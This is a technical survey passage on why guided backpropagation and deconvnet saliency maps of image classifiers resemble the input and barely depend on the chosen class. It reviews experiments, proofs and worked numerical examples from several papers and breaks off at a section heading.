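| Masks applied at each ReLU | Name, when used with pooling switches |
|---|---|
| Forward | SaliNet (the ordinary gradient) |
| Backward | DeConvNet |
| Both | DeSaliNet (the guided rule) |
| Neither | None |

Each of the four mask combinations can either use the switches or put pooled values back in the centre of their windows, which makes eight variants. With neither mask and no switches, the backward pass uses no information from the image. The resulting picture mostly showed the region the chosen neuron can respond to, and the size of that region depended on the architecture rather than the learned weights.

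Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether the maps depend on the neuron. They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, kept the masks and switches fixed, and changed only $e$, which selected the most active neuron, a second neuron chosen at random, or a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer. They did this at the last pooling layer and at the logits, for SaliNet, DeConvNet and DeSaliNet. Changing $e$ barely changed the maps, particularly when they started from the logits. The random neuron had to be one that "still generates a non-zero image", so some neurons evidently gave blank maps. At the pooling layer, a blank map may only mean that the neuron was inactive.

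They concluded that the output depends mainly on the masks and switches, so the pictures describe individual neurons poorly. This also casts doubt on how researchers had been using the deconvnet. Zeiler and Fergus searched a large collection for the images that most excited a neuron, then visualised the neuron on those images. Because such an image is already representative of the neuron, its masks and switches are too, and the picture can look specific to the neuron even if the backward pass barely uses $e$.

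Changing $e$ had little effect, but the maps still contained useful information about the image, since SaliNet and DeSaliNet both emphasised foreground objects, such as people's faces, whichever neuron they started from. Mahendran and Vedaldi use the phrase "nearly uniform" for deconvnet maps from deep layers, which failed to single out the foreground, and not for maps made with the guided rule.

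They measured this selectivity by using the maps and GrabCut, a standard segmentation algorithm, to separate objects from their backgrounds in 4,276 ImageNet pictures. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. With the VGG-16 network, DeSaliNet scored 56.25%, SaliNet 56.33% and DeConvNet 48.16%. A fixed blob in the middle of every picture scored 46.27%. Only 215 of the benchmark's 445 object categories were among the 1,000 classes the networks had learned, so the maps could often locate an object for which the network had no logit. This makes the maps useful for finding objects, and it is also what one would expect if they show the foreground regardless of class.

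### What the masks and switches contain

To find out how much of the image the masks and switches preserve, Mahendran and Vedaldi trained further networks to reconstruct the image from the classifier's output together with the masks, the switches, or both. The reconstruction error with switches alone was 36% lower than with masks alone. With both, it was 46% lower than with masks alone and 15% lower than with switches alone.

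The switches were more useful than the masks for reconstruction, although they contributed least to the sharpness of the pictures in the comparison of the eight variants. These results are compatible because a trained network can learn to use whatever information the switches contain about the image, while a reversed layer uses them only to decide where to put a value. The reconstruction errors therefore measure what $r$ contains, not how much of it reaches the saliency map.

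Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this information to phase in a Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves. The amplitude of each wave is its strength, and the phase is its position. The edges of the original image remain visible if the amplitudes are randomised and the phases are kept. Masks and switches similarly record where filters responded, but not how strongly. The backward ReLU adds polarity by giving the returning signal the same sign as the forward activations. When Mahendran and Vedaldi fed random positive numbers into the top of DeSaliNet and DeConvNet, the output resembled the image with randomised amplitudes.

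### Measurements across classes, weights and labels

The neuron-swap test, which relied on visual inspection, grouped the ordinary gradient with the guided rule. Later measurements match its result for the guided rule but mostly separate the ordinary gradient from that rule.

In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) correlated the maps for a network's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes on 1,000 ImageNet images. In one example, these classes were a Welsh corgi and a black widow spider. The lowest-scoring class is almost never in the picture, so its map should be uninformative and the correlation near zero. For guided backpropagation, the correlation was close to 1 at every layer of VGG-16 they tried, which also suggests that blank maps were uncommon, even for the lowest-scoring classes. For gradients summed over their channels, the correlation was negative.

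In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) applied this measure to photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection. They compared the maps' edge patterns rather than raw pixel values, and found a correlation of 0.99 for guided backpropagation and 0.44 for gradients.

They also tested the maps on photographs containing several kinds of object. In the ordinary pointing game, a method makes one map per object class and scores a hit if the brightest pixel lies on that object. Their restricted version uses the map for the highest-scoring class for every class. A method whose maps depend on the class should do worse in the restricted version, because one map cannot point at every object. Guided backpropagation's hit rate fell only from 48.7% to 47.5%, while that of gradients fell from 52.7% to 45.1%. Grad-CAM,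 which makes coarse maps from the last convolutional layer, fell from 74.1% to 48.9%.

Khakzar and colleagues add that gradient maps still looked insensitive to the class in many images, and that earlier papers contradict one another on this point. The disagreement is only about gradients, not guided backpropagation. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* found the same insensitivity by measuring distances between guided maps for different logits, and Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found it in *When Explanations Lie* by comparing the correct class with a random one. Sixt and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the problem partly because common datasets such as ImageNet have only one kind of object per image. If a photograph contains only a dog, a map that shows the dog for every class looks like a good explanation of "dog".

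The meaning of such numbers depends on which classes are compared. The scores for two cat breeds may depend on many of the same pixels, so similar maps for the two highest classes could be accurate. *READ* (2026), a study of saliency maps for video models, reports one comparison with the runner-up class and another with a random class. Near-identical maps are hardest to defend when the other class is absent from the image, as in the comparison by Rebuffi and colleagues.

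The claim about weights is closely related to the claim about classes. Choosing "dog" instead of "cat" replaces one starting vector $w_c$ with another, and randomizing the last layer replaces it with a random vector. Neither step changes any forward mask, so a method that gives nearly the same pattern for very different starting vectors will tend to be insensitive to both. The tests by Adebayo and colleagues extend the finding to other later layers, whose weights do affect forward masks. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, still treat this reduced sensitivity as a fact that a theory must explain. The map does depend on some of the weights, though, because randomizing the earliest filters visibly changes it.

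A guided map that is insensitive to the later weights may still depend on the training labels, because a network trained on shuffled labels may learn different filters in its early layers, where the map is sensitive to change. Adebayo and colleagues introduced a shuffled-label test, but the follow-up studies by Khakzar and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues repeated only the weight test.

### Can subtracting two maps recover the class?

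Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, argue that guided maps do contain information about the class and that the usual rescaling hides it. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC. For validation images with several labelled classes, they made a guided map for each class and compared the maps in pairs.

They first reduced each map to ones and zeros, according to whether a pixel had a positive value. The share of pixels on which two maps agreed was close to 1 for every pair. They then compared the average values of the original maps, before any rescaling, using

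$$\text{Avg-Diff} = \frac{|a_1 - a_2|}{\max(a_1, a_2)},$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two averages. The results ranged from 0 to 0.8, and at 0.8 one map is on average five times as strong as the other.

This shows that the class affects the strength of the map, but not that it affects the pattern, since two maps that differ only by a factor of five would give exactly these results. A difference in strength is also compatible with the theory that Gu and Tresp dispute. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* derives an approximation for trained networks in which the class contributes only a scale factor, which normalisation removes.

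Their method for bringing out the class information, enhanced guided backpropagation, does not use the difference in strength either. It divides each map by the sum of its values, subtracts one from the other and keeps the positive part. For classes $k$ and $m$, with maps $s^k$ and $s^m$ and sums $|s^k|$ and $|s^m|$, the enhanced map for class $k$ is

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{s^k}{|s^k|} - \frac{s^m}{|s^m|}\right).$$

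Gu and Tresp apply this separately to the red, green and blue channels, because a joint sum could wipe out a whole channel for one class. They divide by the sum rather than the maximum because the largest values are noisy and often outliers.

Suppose the guided maps for "cat" and "dog" are $(4, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$. The Avg-Diff is 0.5, but dividing each map by its sum gives $(0.667, 0.333)$ for both, so their difference is zero. If the dog map is instead $(2, 1.1)$, the enhanced maps are about $(0.022, 0)$ for "cat" and $(0, 0.022)$ for "dog". Rescaled for display, they become $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which look like opposites even though the original maps are almost proportional.

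After the division, any two maps each sum to 1, so their difference sums to 0 and its positive and negative parts are equal in total size. Unless the two maps are exactly proportional, the procedure therefore highlights some pixels for each class, even if the maps differ only by noise. Two different-looking pictures are thus no evidence of class information, and the method has to be judged by whether the highlighted pixels affect the network's output.

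Gu and Tresp tested this by attacking VGG-16 with three standard methods for making adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a network misclassify them. Ordinary guided maps looked the same before and after a successful attack. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* reports the same result for an image of a panda that was misclassified as a "busby", a tall fur hat, after an attack. The enhanced maps did change. For a photograph of a vulture, the enhanced map highlighted the head when the attack failed and the wings when the network misclassified the bird as a kite.

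Gu and Tresp argue that a saliency method should reflect the network's decision, so the map should change when the decision does, even if the vulture is still in the image. That is the right standard for explaining a model, and ordinary guided maps fail their test of it.

Their quantitative experiment is better evidence for the enhanced maps. They altered the pixels that each saliency method ranked highest in successfully attacked images and measured how often the network returned to the correct class. Accuracy recovered more with the enhanced maps than with the other methods. Altering pixels can disrupt an attack even when the ranking doesn't explain the network's decision, but the enhanced maps' advantage suggests that the small differences between guided maps are not all noise.

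This counts against the strongest version of the charge, that guided maps contain no information about the class. But the single guided map that people usually look at is still nearly the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier method by Gu, Tresp and Yinchong Yang, which subtracts two maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation, another modified backpropagation method. They argue that the subtraction does not solve the underlying problem.

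Gu and Tresp also say that their approach explains where the difference between two logits comes from. But subtracting one guided map from another does not give the guided map of the difference between their logits, as it would with gradients. Dividing each map by its own sum changes the result further, so the enhanced map has no such direct connection to the gap between the logits. They could have run a more direct test on the PASCAL VOC photographs, which contain several labelled classes, by checking whether the enhanced map for "dog" falls on the dog and the one for "cat" on the cat. Instead, they evaluated the enhanced maps on attacked ImageNet images.

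## Why the map resembles the input image

A guided map looks like a sketch of the input photograph. The resemblance is even closer in a network with random weights, although such a network has learned nothing. To explain this, Weili Nie, Yang Zhang and Ankit Patel proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) that in a random network with one convolutional layer and enough filters, the guided map is approximately the input image, whichever class one chooses. Sixt and colleagues cite this analysis for guided backpropagation, since their own proof covers other modified backpropagation methods.

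### The argument for one convolutional layer

The network has $N$ filters, a ReLU after each, and a final layer of weights leading to the logits. It has no bias terms. Let $y_j$ be the $j$-th patch of the image, written as a list of $p$ numbers, and let $P_j$ be the matrix that cuts this patch out, so that $y_j = P_j x$. Each filter $w_i$ is also a list of $p$ numbers. If $v_{ij}$ is the weight from filter $i$ at position $j$ to the chosen logit, the logit is

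$$S = \sum_j \sum_i v_{ij}\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top y_j),$$

and the guided map is

$$R_0 = \sum_j P_j^\top \sum_i \mathbf{1}[w_i^\top y_j > 0]\; \mathrm{ReLU}(v_{ij})\; w_i .$$

The matrix $P_j^\top$ places a patch at its original position in an otherwise empty image. The map is therefore a sum of filters, each placed wherever it was active and multiplied by a coefficient. Nie and colleagues assume that the weights in both layers are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.

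The forward mask keeps a filter only if $w_i^\top y_j$ is positive, which means that the filter points within 90 degrees of the patch. Every kept filter has a positive component along the patch. Its components in the perpendicular directions are as likely to be negative as positive, so they cancel on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[w^\top y > 0]\, w\big] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \, \frac{y}{\|y\|}.$$

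The backward mask makes the coefficients non-negative. Each coefficient becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{ij})$, which has the positive average $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Without the mask, about half of the kept filters would enter the sum with a minus sign and point away from the patch.

Since the two layers' weights are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. With many filters the inner sum comes close to $N$ times that average, and

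$$R_0 \approx \frac{N\sigma^2}{2\pi} \sum_j P_j^\top \frac{y_j}{\|y_j\|}.$$

The overlapping patches then add up to the image if all patches have the same norm and every pixel lies in the same number of patches. The right-hand side does not depend on the class. The weights $v_{ij}$ differ between classes, but their average is the same once the backward mask has removed the negative ones.

The proof needs less than Gaussian weights, and Zheng and colleagues assume only that the filters have no preferred direction.

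### Eight filters in a plane

The geometry is easiest to see with patches of two pixels, where each filter is an arrow in the plane. Take eight filters of length 1 at 45-degree steps, starting at 0 degrees, and an input of length 1 at 22.5 degrees. The filters within 90 degrees of the input are those at −45, 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The forward mask removes the other four. Two classes, A and B, give the active filters these weights:

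| Filter | As a vector | Weight to A | Weight to B | Guided signal for A | Guided signal for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | (0.71, −0.71) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0° | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90° | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding up the filters with their weights gives the gradients, and adding them with their guided signals gives the guided maps:

| | Class A | Class B | Cosine between A and B |
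|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −0.41) | (1, 2.41) | 0 |
| Guided map | (1.71, 0.29) | (1.71, 1.71) | 0.82 |

The two gradients are at right angles, so a small change to the input along one class's gradient does not, to first order, change the other class's score. The guided maps are only 35 degrees apart. They lie on either side of the input, 13 degrees from it for class A and 22.5 degrees for class B, while each gradient is 45 degrees from it.

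Raising the second pixel by 0.1 lowers the score for A by 0.04 and raises the score for B by 0.24. The guided maps give this pixel a positive value for both classes, so the map for A has the wrong sign there.

The four active filters add up to (2.41, 1), which points in the same direction as the input. Suppose each active filter's weight is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The guided rule then keeps each filter in half of the 16 combinations, so the average guided map is half of this sum, while the average gradient is zero.

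Part of the argument holds for any weights, trained or random, as long as the network has one hidden layer and no biases. Multiplying the guided map by the image, pixel by pixel, and adding up the products gives

$$R_0^\top x = \sum_j \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(v_{ij})\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top y_j),$$

which is the sum of all the positive contributions to the logit. It can never be negative, so the guided map never points away from the image. The same product with the gradient gives the logit itself, which can have either sign. For class A above, the guided product is 1.69 and the logit is 0.77. The difference is the contribution of the filter at 45 degrees, which the backward mask removed.

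### Why the gradient map turns into noise

The gradient uses the same active filters but multiplies each by $v_{ij}$, including its sign. A random weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so each filter contributes zero on average, leaving only random fluctuations. In a sum of $N$ independent terms, the fluctuations grow like $\sqrt{N}$, while the part of the guided map that points along the patch grows like $N$. Adding filters therefore makes the guided map clearer but leaves the gradient map as noisy as before.

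The deconvnet has non-negative coefficients but no forward mask, so it adds up filters pointing in all directions, which also average to zero. In this small network, the formula for the deconvnet map does not contain the image, so the map would be the same for every photograph. Nie and colleagues conclude that, after rescaling, the gradient and deconvnet maps both behave like Gaussian noise.

Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, derive a more general result that covers all three rules. They consider Gaussian vectors, each multiplied by a number whose expected value $g(z)$ depends only on $z$, the vector's component along some hidden direction. The average of the products points along that direction, with a length equal to the expected slope of $g$. In a random network the filters are the Gaussian vectors and the patch gives the hidden direction. For $\sigma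 = 1$ the rules differ as follows:

| Rule | $g(z)$ | Expected slope | Average points along the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | No |
| Deconvnet | 0.4 | 0 | No |
| Guided | 0.4 if $z > 0$, otherwise 0 | 0.16 | Yes |

The guided rule is the only one of the three whose coefficients are larger, on average, for filters that match the patch.

The gradient map of a random network is noisy because the logit is a random function of the image, and the gradient correctly measures how small changes to the image affect it. If a map for such a network shows a recognisable cat, the cat must come from something other than learned weights. Nie and colleagues accept that the gradient map of a trained network can highlight pixels relevant to the class.

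### How close the map comes to the image

The theorem's last step treats all patch norms as equal. In photographs they are not. According to the formula, the value at pixel $t$ is proportional to

$$x_t \sum_{j \,\ni\, t} \frac{1}{\|y_j\|},$$

where the sum runs over the patches that contain the pixel. A bright patch $(8, 6)$ has norm 10 and a dark patch $(0.8, 0.6)$ has norm 1, so if they do not overlap, both come back as $(0.8, 0.6)$. The map keeps the pattern inside each patch and loses the difference in brightness between them. Even with unlimited filters, then, the guided map is an image with its local contrast evened out, and it equals the original only in the special case of equal norms.

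The number of patches per pixel can also vary. Nie and colleagues mention this problem at the borders of the image, where padding helps, but a filter that moves more than one pixel at a time can cause it everywhere. Their test network has filters 7 pixels wide that move 2 pixels at a time. A pixel away from the border falls under 3 or 4 filter positions along each axis, so it lies in 9, 12 or 16 patches. The formula then predicts a fine grid on top of the image. They report grid-like textures in the maps of ResNet-50 in their supplement, and suspect that the skip connections cause them. ResNet-50 also starts with 7-by-7 filters that move 2 pixels at a time, so uneven coverage may be part of the cause.

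The proof uses $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$ as the average for both masks, but this is the average over only the filters or weights that a mask keeps. Counting the removed ones as zero halves the average for each mask, so the paper's overall constant is four times too big. This doesn't affect the displayed map when a program rescales it, because rescaling removes any constant factor.

The number of filters needed depends on their size. *Sub-Gaussian estimators of the mean of a random vector* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2017) gives the mean squared error of an average of $N$ random vectors as the sum of the variances of their components, divided by $N$. A filter with $p$ weights has $p$ components, so Nie and colleagues infer that an error of $\epsilon$ requires on the order of $p/\epsilon^2$ filters. A 3-by-3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, and they estimate that an error below 0.1 requires at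 most on the order of a thousand such filters.

This estimate is optimistic because the error of 0.1 is absolute, while the average that the sum has to approximate has a length of only 0.4 (for $\sigma = 1$, counting the removed filters as zero). The random coefficients also add error. With both included, the squared error for a single patch, relative to the squared length of the average, is about $\pi^2 p / N$. Reducing the relative error to a tenth would take about 27,000 filters of this size, but the first layer of VGG-16 has 64.

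Recognisable pictures need far fewer filters, because each pixel sums contributions from every patch that covers it, so the true values add up while the errors partly cancel. If $m$ patches cover each pixel, the relative squared error of the picture is roughly $\pi^2 p / (Nm)$. Larger filters make each patch less accurate but also overlap more.

### Local connections

Nie and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a dense one, in which every hidden unit takes input from the whole image. Both had random weights and one hidden layer, with 256 filters of size 7 by 7 by 3 in the convolutional network and 4,096 units in the dense one. The researchers made gradient, deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps for each network from a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a tabby cat. Only the guided backpropagation map of the convolutional network showed a recognisable cat.

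The theory predicts that the dense network will fail, because its only "patch" is the whole image. That makes $p$ 150,528, so the network would need far more than 4,096 units to average out the noise.

They then varied the width of both networks. The guided map improved as the convolutional network went from 8 to 64 filters and as the dense network went from 5,000 to 70,000 units. The dense network took so many resources to run that they had to shrink its input to 64 by 64 pixels. They judged that even with 70,000 units it did not match the convolutional network with 64 filters, and took this as confirmation that local connections contribute to the map's quality.

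The error formula, which assumes equal patch norms, gives a rough estimate of the cosine between the guided map and the image in each case:

| Network | Weights per filter or unit | Filters or units | Patches per pixel | Estimated cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 147 | 64 | 12 | 0.59 |
| Convolutional | 147 | 256 | 12 | 0.83 |
| Dense, full-size image | 150,528 | 4,096 | 1 | 0.05 |
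| Dense, small image | 12,288 | 70,000 | 1 | 0.61 |

By this estimate, the network with 70,000 dense units should do about as well as the one with 64 filters, yet its picture looked worse. This may be because the convolutional network's picture had about 12 times as many pixels, so a viewer's eye could average the noise over more of them. The comparison was visual and used different image sizes, so it does not measure how much local connections help at a given resolution. It does show that they can produce the effect with far fewer weights, since the 64 filters have fewer than 10,000 in total and the 70,000 dense units have 860 million.

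### What max-pooling does for the deconvnet

The theory implies that a deconvnet should produce noise, but Zeiler and Fergus got recognisable pictures from one. Their network had max-pooling, and Samek, Binder and colleagues had already observed in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) that, apart from the classifier's output, a deconvnet gets image-specific information only from the pooling switches. This fits the deconvnet's failure on the higher layers of the network that Springenberg and colleagues built without pooling.

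Nie and colleagues explain how the switches do this. A pooling window passes on the largest of several ReLU outputs. Since ReLU outputs are never negative, the selected unit has a positive input unless every output in the window is zero. In the backward pass, the switches send the signal only to the selected units, so they block most of the signals that the forward mask would block if the deconvnet had one. The remaining filters point towards their patches, and the backward ReLU has made their coefficients non-negative, so their sum again resembles the image.

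The substitution is imperfect in two ways. First, the switch selects a unit even when every unit in the window is off, and the deconvnet then passes a signal to a filter that does not match its patch. If each unit in a 2-by-2 window were on with probability one half, independently of the others, this would happen in one window out of 16. It should happen more often in practice, because neighbouring units have overlapping input patches and tend to be off together. Second, the switches leave out every active unit that isn't the largest in its window. With the same probabilities, an average of two units per window would be on, and at most one would get the signal.

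Larger windows make the first problem rarer and the second more common. Nie and colleagues infer that a deconvnet with max-pooling can never recover the image perfectly, however many filters it has, and suggest this could explain the odd texture in deconvnet pictures. The second problem seems less serious, since leaving out some matching filters only reduces how many are averaged.

One of the paper's experiments tested this explanation by adding a single max-pooling layer to the random convolutional network and changing nothing else. The deconvnet map went from noise to a recognisable cat, while the guided map stayed recognisable and the gradient map stayed noisy. This is the cleanest of the paper's experiments because one change had the predicted effect on one method and no visible effect on the other two.

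### Deeper random networks

In a deeper network, the signal passed back through the layers above takes the place of the weights $v_{ij}$ at the first layer's ReLUs. The one-layer argument still works if the entries of this signal behave like independent Gaussian variables with mean zero, and Nie and colleagues argue that they approximately do. Each entry is a sum over many units in the next layer, and the central limit theorem makes such a sum nearly Gaussian. For the mean to be zero, they also need each weight to be independent of whether its unit is on. They justify this by saying that a unit has so many inputs that a single weight hardly affects whether it is on.

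That approximation leaves out the effect that produces the image in the first layer. A unit that is on tends to have weights that match its input. The tendency is tiny for any one weight but adds up over many units. This effect should strengthen the resemblance, because it gives larger signals to the units that responded most to the image. Zheng and colleagues base their account of deep networks on this dependence between weights and input.

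Experiments support the conclusion, though not every step of the argument. In a VGG-16 with random weights, a network with 16 weight layers and max-pooling, the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps both reproduced the cat in the input image in fine detail, while the gradient map was noise. A ResNet-50 with random weights gave similar results, apart from the grid-like textures.

### Trained networks

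Training breaks the assumption of independent Gaussian weights, and the paper replaces its proof with two looser observations.

Training makes some parts of the image disappear from the map because the filters no longer point in all directions. If all the filters lie within a narrow cone, a patch pointing the opposite way activates none of them and contributes nothing to the map. Nie and colleagues call such regions "dead zones". Filters in a trained first layer mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges probably drop out there, and later convolutional layers remove more patches. The guided map of a trained network is therefore a partial copy of the image, made from the remaining patches. It looks much like the output of an edge detector, but leaves out some of the background that an edge detector would show.

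The second observation is meant to explain why the remaining picture does not depend on the class. In VGG-16 the convolutional layers feed into a dense layer of 4,096 units called fc1. The paper picks two of these units at random, numbers 26 and 44, and plots a histogram of the weights leading into each. Both histograms are narrow and bell-shaped, and they are almost identical. From this the paper infers that the backward pass from any fc1 unit gives nearly the same picture, $F(x)$. If $u_m$ is the non-negative signal that the chosen class sends to unit $m$, the map is

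$$R_0 \approx \sum_m u_m F(x) = \Big(\sum_m u_m\Big) F(x).$$

The class affects only the sum in brackets, which rescaling removes.

Similar histograms do not imply similar maps, because a histogram shows how often each value occurs but not which input has which weight. In the example with eight filters, classes A and B have identical histograms, each with three weights of 1 and one of −1, yet their gradients are at right angles. If similar histograms were enough to make the maps similar, gradient maps would be as insensitive to the class as guided maps. The backward mask must therefore be what makes guided maps less sensitive to the class, as it is in the random case. Even with the mask, the guided maps for A and B have a cosine of 0.82 rather than 1.

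The conclusion may still be right, because many different sets of weights can produce nearly the same guided map when each map averages over thousands of filters. But for trained networks, the paper supports it mainly with experiments.

### Testing the trained network

Nie and colleagues made saliency maps for an image of a tabby cat using three logits of a trained VGG-16, the highest and two chosen at random. The gradient map changed greatly between logits, while the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps hardly changed.

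To measure this on more images, they took 10,000 pictures from the ImageNet test set, chose two logits at random for each, and calculated the distance between the two normalised maps. The average distance was much larger for gradients than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation, in both a random and a trained VGG-16. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for the deconvnet than for guided backpropagation.

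For two maps scaled to length 1, this distance is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. In the eight-filter example, it is 1.41 for the gradients and 0.61 for the guided maps. A small distance is strong evidence that a method ignores the class. Two unrelated noise maps are far apart, however, so a large distance is only weak evidence that a method explains the class. In the random VGG-16, for example, gradient maps differed greatly between logits that did not represent any learned class.

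Nie and colleagues also tested an adversarial image of a panda, which VGG-16 misclassified as a "busby". They made it with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. The attack changes the predicted class and the masks of intermediate layers but leaves the image almost unchanged. They reasoned that a method sensitive to the class should therefore give a very different map, while one that recovers the image should give nearly the same map. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps stayed nearly the same.

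This result is what we would expect if guided backpropagation recovers the image, although it comes from only one image. The gradient result is harder to interpret because, as Smilkov and colleagues found, gradients can fluctuate strongly between images that look identical. A gradient map could therefore change after an attack without reflecting the new decision. A better control would add an equally small change that doesn't alter the prediction.

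The last experiment tested which trained layers shape the guided map. In one version, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left everything above it random. The more convolutional layers they loaded, the more of the background disappeared from the map. Once they had loaded the weights up to the first layer of the fifth and last convolutional block, loading the rest, including all the dense layers, made almost no difference. The dense layers turn the detected features into class scores, so a map that barely depends on their weights cannot show how the network chose between classes.

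In the other version they loaded all the trained weights except those of one layer:

| Layer left random | Guided map |
|---|---|
| First layer of block 1 | Blurry |
| First layer of block 3 | Clean, with much of the background |
| First layer of block 5 | Clean, without the background |

The earlier the random layer, the more the map changed, because the backward pass builds the map by adding together copies of the first layer's filters. The layers above only determine which filters are used and how strongly. If the filters are random, the map can no longer consist of clean edges.

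The experiments indicate that the map depends on what the convolutional layers respond to in the image and hardly at all on how the dense layers use those responses. The paper's claim that guided maps are "unrelated to the network decisions" is too broad, because the network bases its decisions on features detected by the same trained convolutional weights that determine which patches remain in the map.

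## Why depth and training do not remove the effect

In their argument about deep networks, Nie and colleagues neglect the dependence between a layer's weights and which of its units are on. This dependence arises because each weight matrix is used in both passes. $W_2$ determines which second-layer units are on, and the backward pass uses it again to carry the signal down to the first layer. The signal arriving there therefore depends on what the first layer computed for the image. Part of the effect on the map holds for any weights, including trained ones.

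### A product that cannot fall

Take a network without bias terms and write $u_l = D_l B_l R_l$ for the signal that gets through both masks at layer $l$. As *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* proves, the guided rule keeps exactly those units whose activation multiplied by the arriving signal is positive. For the inner product of signal and activations, this gives

$$\begin{aligned}
R_{l-1}^\top h_{l-1} &= u_l^\top W_l h_{l-1} = u_l^\top z_l \\
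&= \sum_i \max(0,\; R_{l,i}\, h_{l,i}) \\
&\ge \sum_i R_{l,i}\, h_{l,i} = R_l^\top h_l .
\end{aligned}$$

The first line moves the weight matrix from the signal to the activations. The second holds because $z = h$ for every unit that is on. The third puts the negative terms back, which cannot raise the sum. The inner product therefore never decreases as guided backpropagation moves down a layer. At the top it equals the logit $S_c$, so at the bottom $R_0^\top x \ge S_c$.

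With the ordinary gradient, which removes no negative terms, the product equals the logit at every layer. In the earlier four-unit example, the image was $(2, 1)$ and the score was 1. The image's product with the gradient $(2, -3)$ is 1, and its product with the guided map $(2, -1)$ is 3. The guided product is larger by 2 because the backward mask removed unit 2's contribution of $-2$. The product with the deconvnet's map $(-1, 2)$ is 0, below the score, because the deconvnet also sends a signal through a unit whose forward input is negative.

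Max-pooling does not affect the result, since the backward signal goes to the unit that supplied the forward value. Biases, however, subtract $u_l^\top b_l$ at each layer, so large positive biases can make the product fall. VGG-16 has biases, and the batch normalisation in ResNet-50 adds a constant to each channel, so the inequality is only a guide for these networks.

The result also does not determine the angle between the map and the image. The cosine of that angle is their inner product divided by both lengths, and the map's length can grow faster than the product. Suppose the image is $(1, 0)$ and a network has two units with weights $(2, 10)$ and $(1, 10)$, which enter the score with weights 1 and −1. The gradient is $(1, 0)$, which equals the image. The guided rule drops the second unit and gives $(2, 10)$. The inner product rises from 1 to 2, but the cosine falls from 1 to about 0.2.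 This happens because the units' large second components cancel in the gradient, while the guided rule removes one and leaves the other. To show that guided maps look like the image, one must also show that such components stay small.

### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues explained the insensitivity of several related methods without reference to the input image. One of these methods is the $z^+$ rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP methods distribute a logit over the units of the layer below, then distribute each unit's share over the units below it, and so on down to the pixels. The $z^+$ rule divides a unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions to the unit's sum. If three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, they get three quarters, one quarter and nothing.

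These fractions depend on the image but not on the backward signal. For a given image, each backward step therefore multiplies the signal by a fixed matrix with no negative entries, and the map is $A_1 A_2 \cdots A_L\, r$, where $r$ is the starting signal for the chosen class.

Suppose every layer has the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

(dividing it by 3 would turn the entries into proper fractions without changing any direction). Two classes start with signals at right angles:

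| Layers passed | Signal for class 1 | Signal for class 2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |
| 4 | (41, 40) | (40, 41) | 0.9997 |

After four layers, the product of the matrices has columns $(41, 40)$ and $(40, 41)$, which are almost the same vector. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector $c$ has rank 1 and can be written as $c\gamma^\top$, so it turns any starting signal $r$ into $(\gamma^\top r)\,c$. The class then affects only the scalar $\gamma^\top r$, and Sixt and Landgraf (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the usual normalisation removes that too.

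Negative entries can prevent this. The matrix with rows $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$ rotates every signal by 45 degrees and lengthens it, so two perpendicular signals stay perpendicular through any number of such layers.

Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of a sequence of non-negative matrices converges to rank 1 if the matrices approach a limit, except when that limit has a zero column or two columns at right angles. Multiplying $A_1$, the matrix nearest the image, by a non-negative vector adds up its columns with non-negative coefficients, so the map must lie in the cone between those columns. Each matrix from a later layer narrows the cone further, and the choice of class only determines where in the remaining cone the map lies. The matrix nearest the image therefore influences the map much more than the last layers do.

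The exceptions matter for convolutional networks. Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if they share no non-zero entries, and units far apart in a convolutional layer share no inputs. Signals that start at distant positions therefore mix slowly, and a map can keep coarse information about location after losing everything else.

### Why the theorem does not cover guided backpropagation

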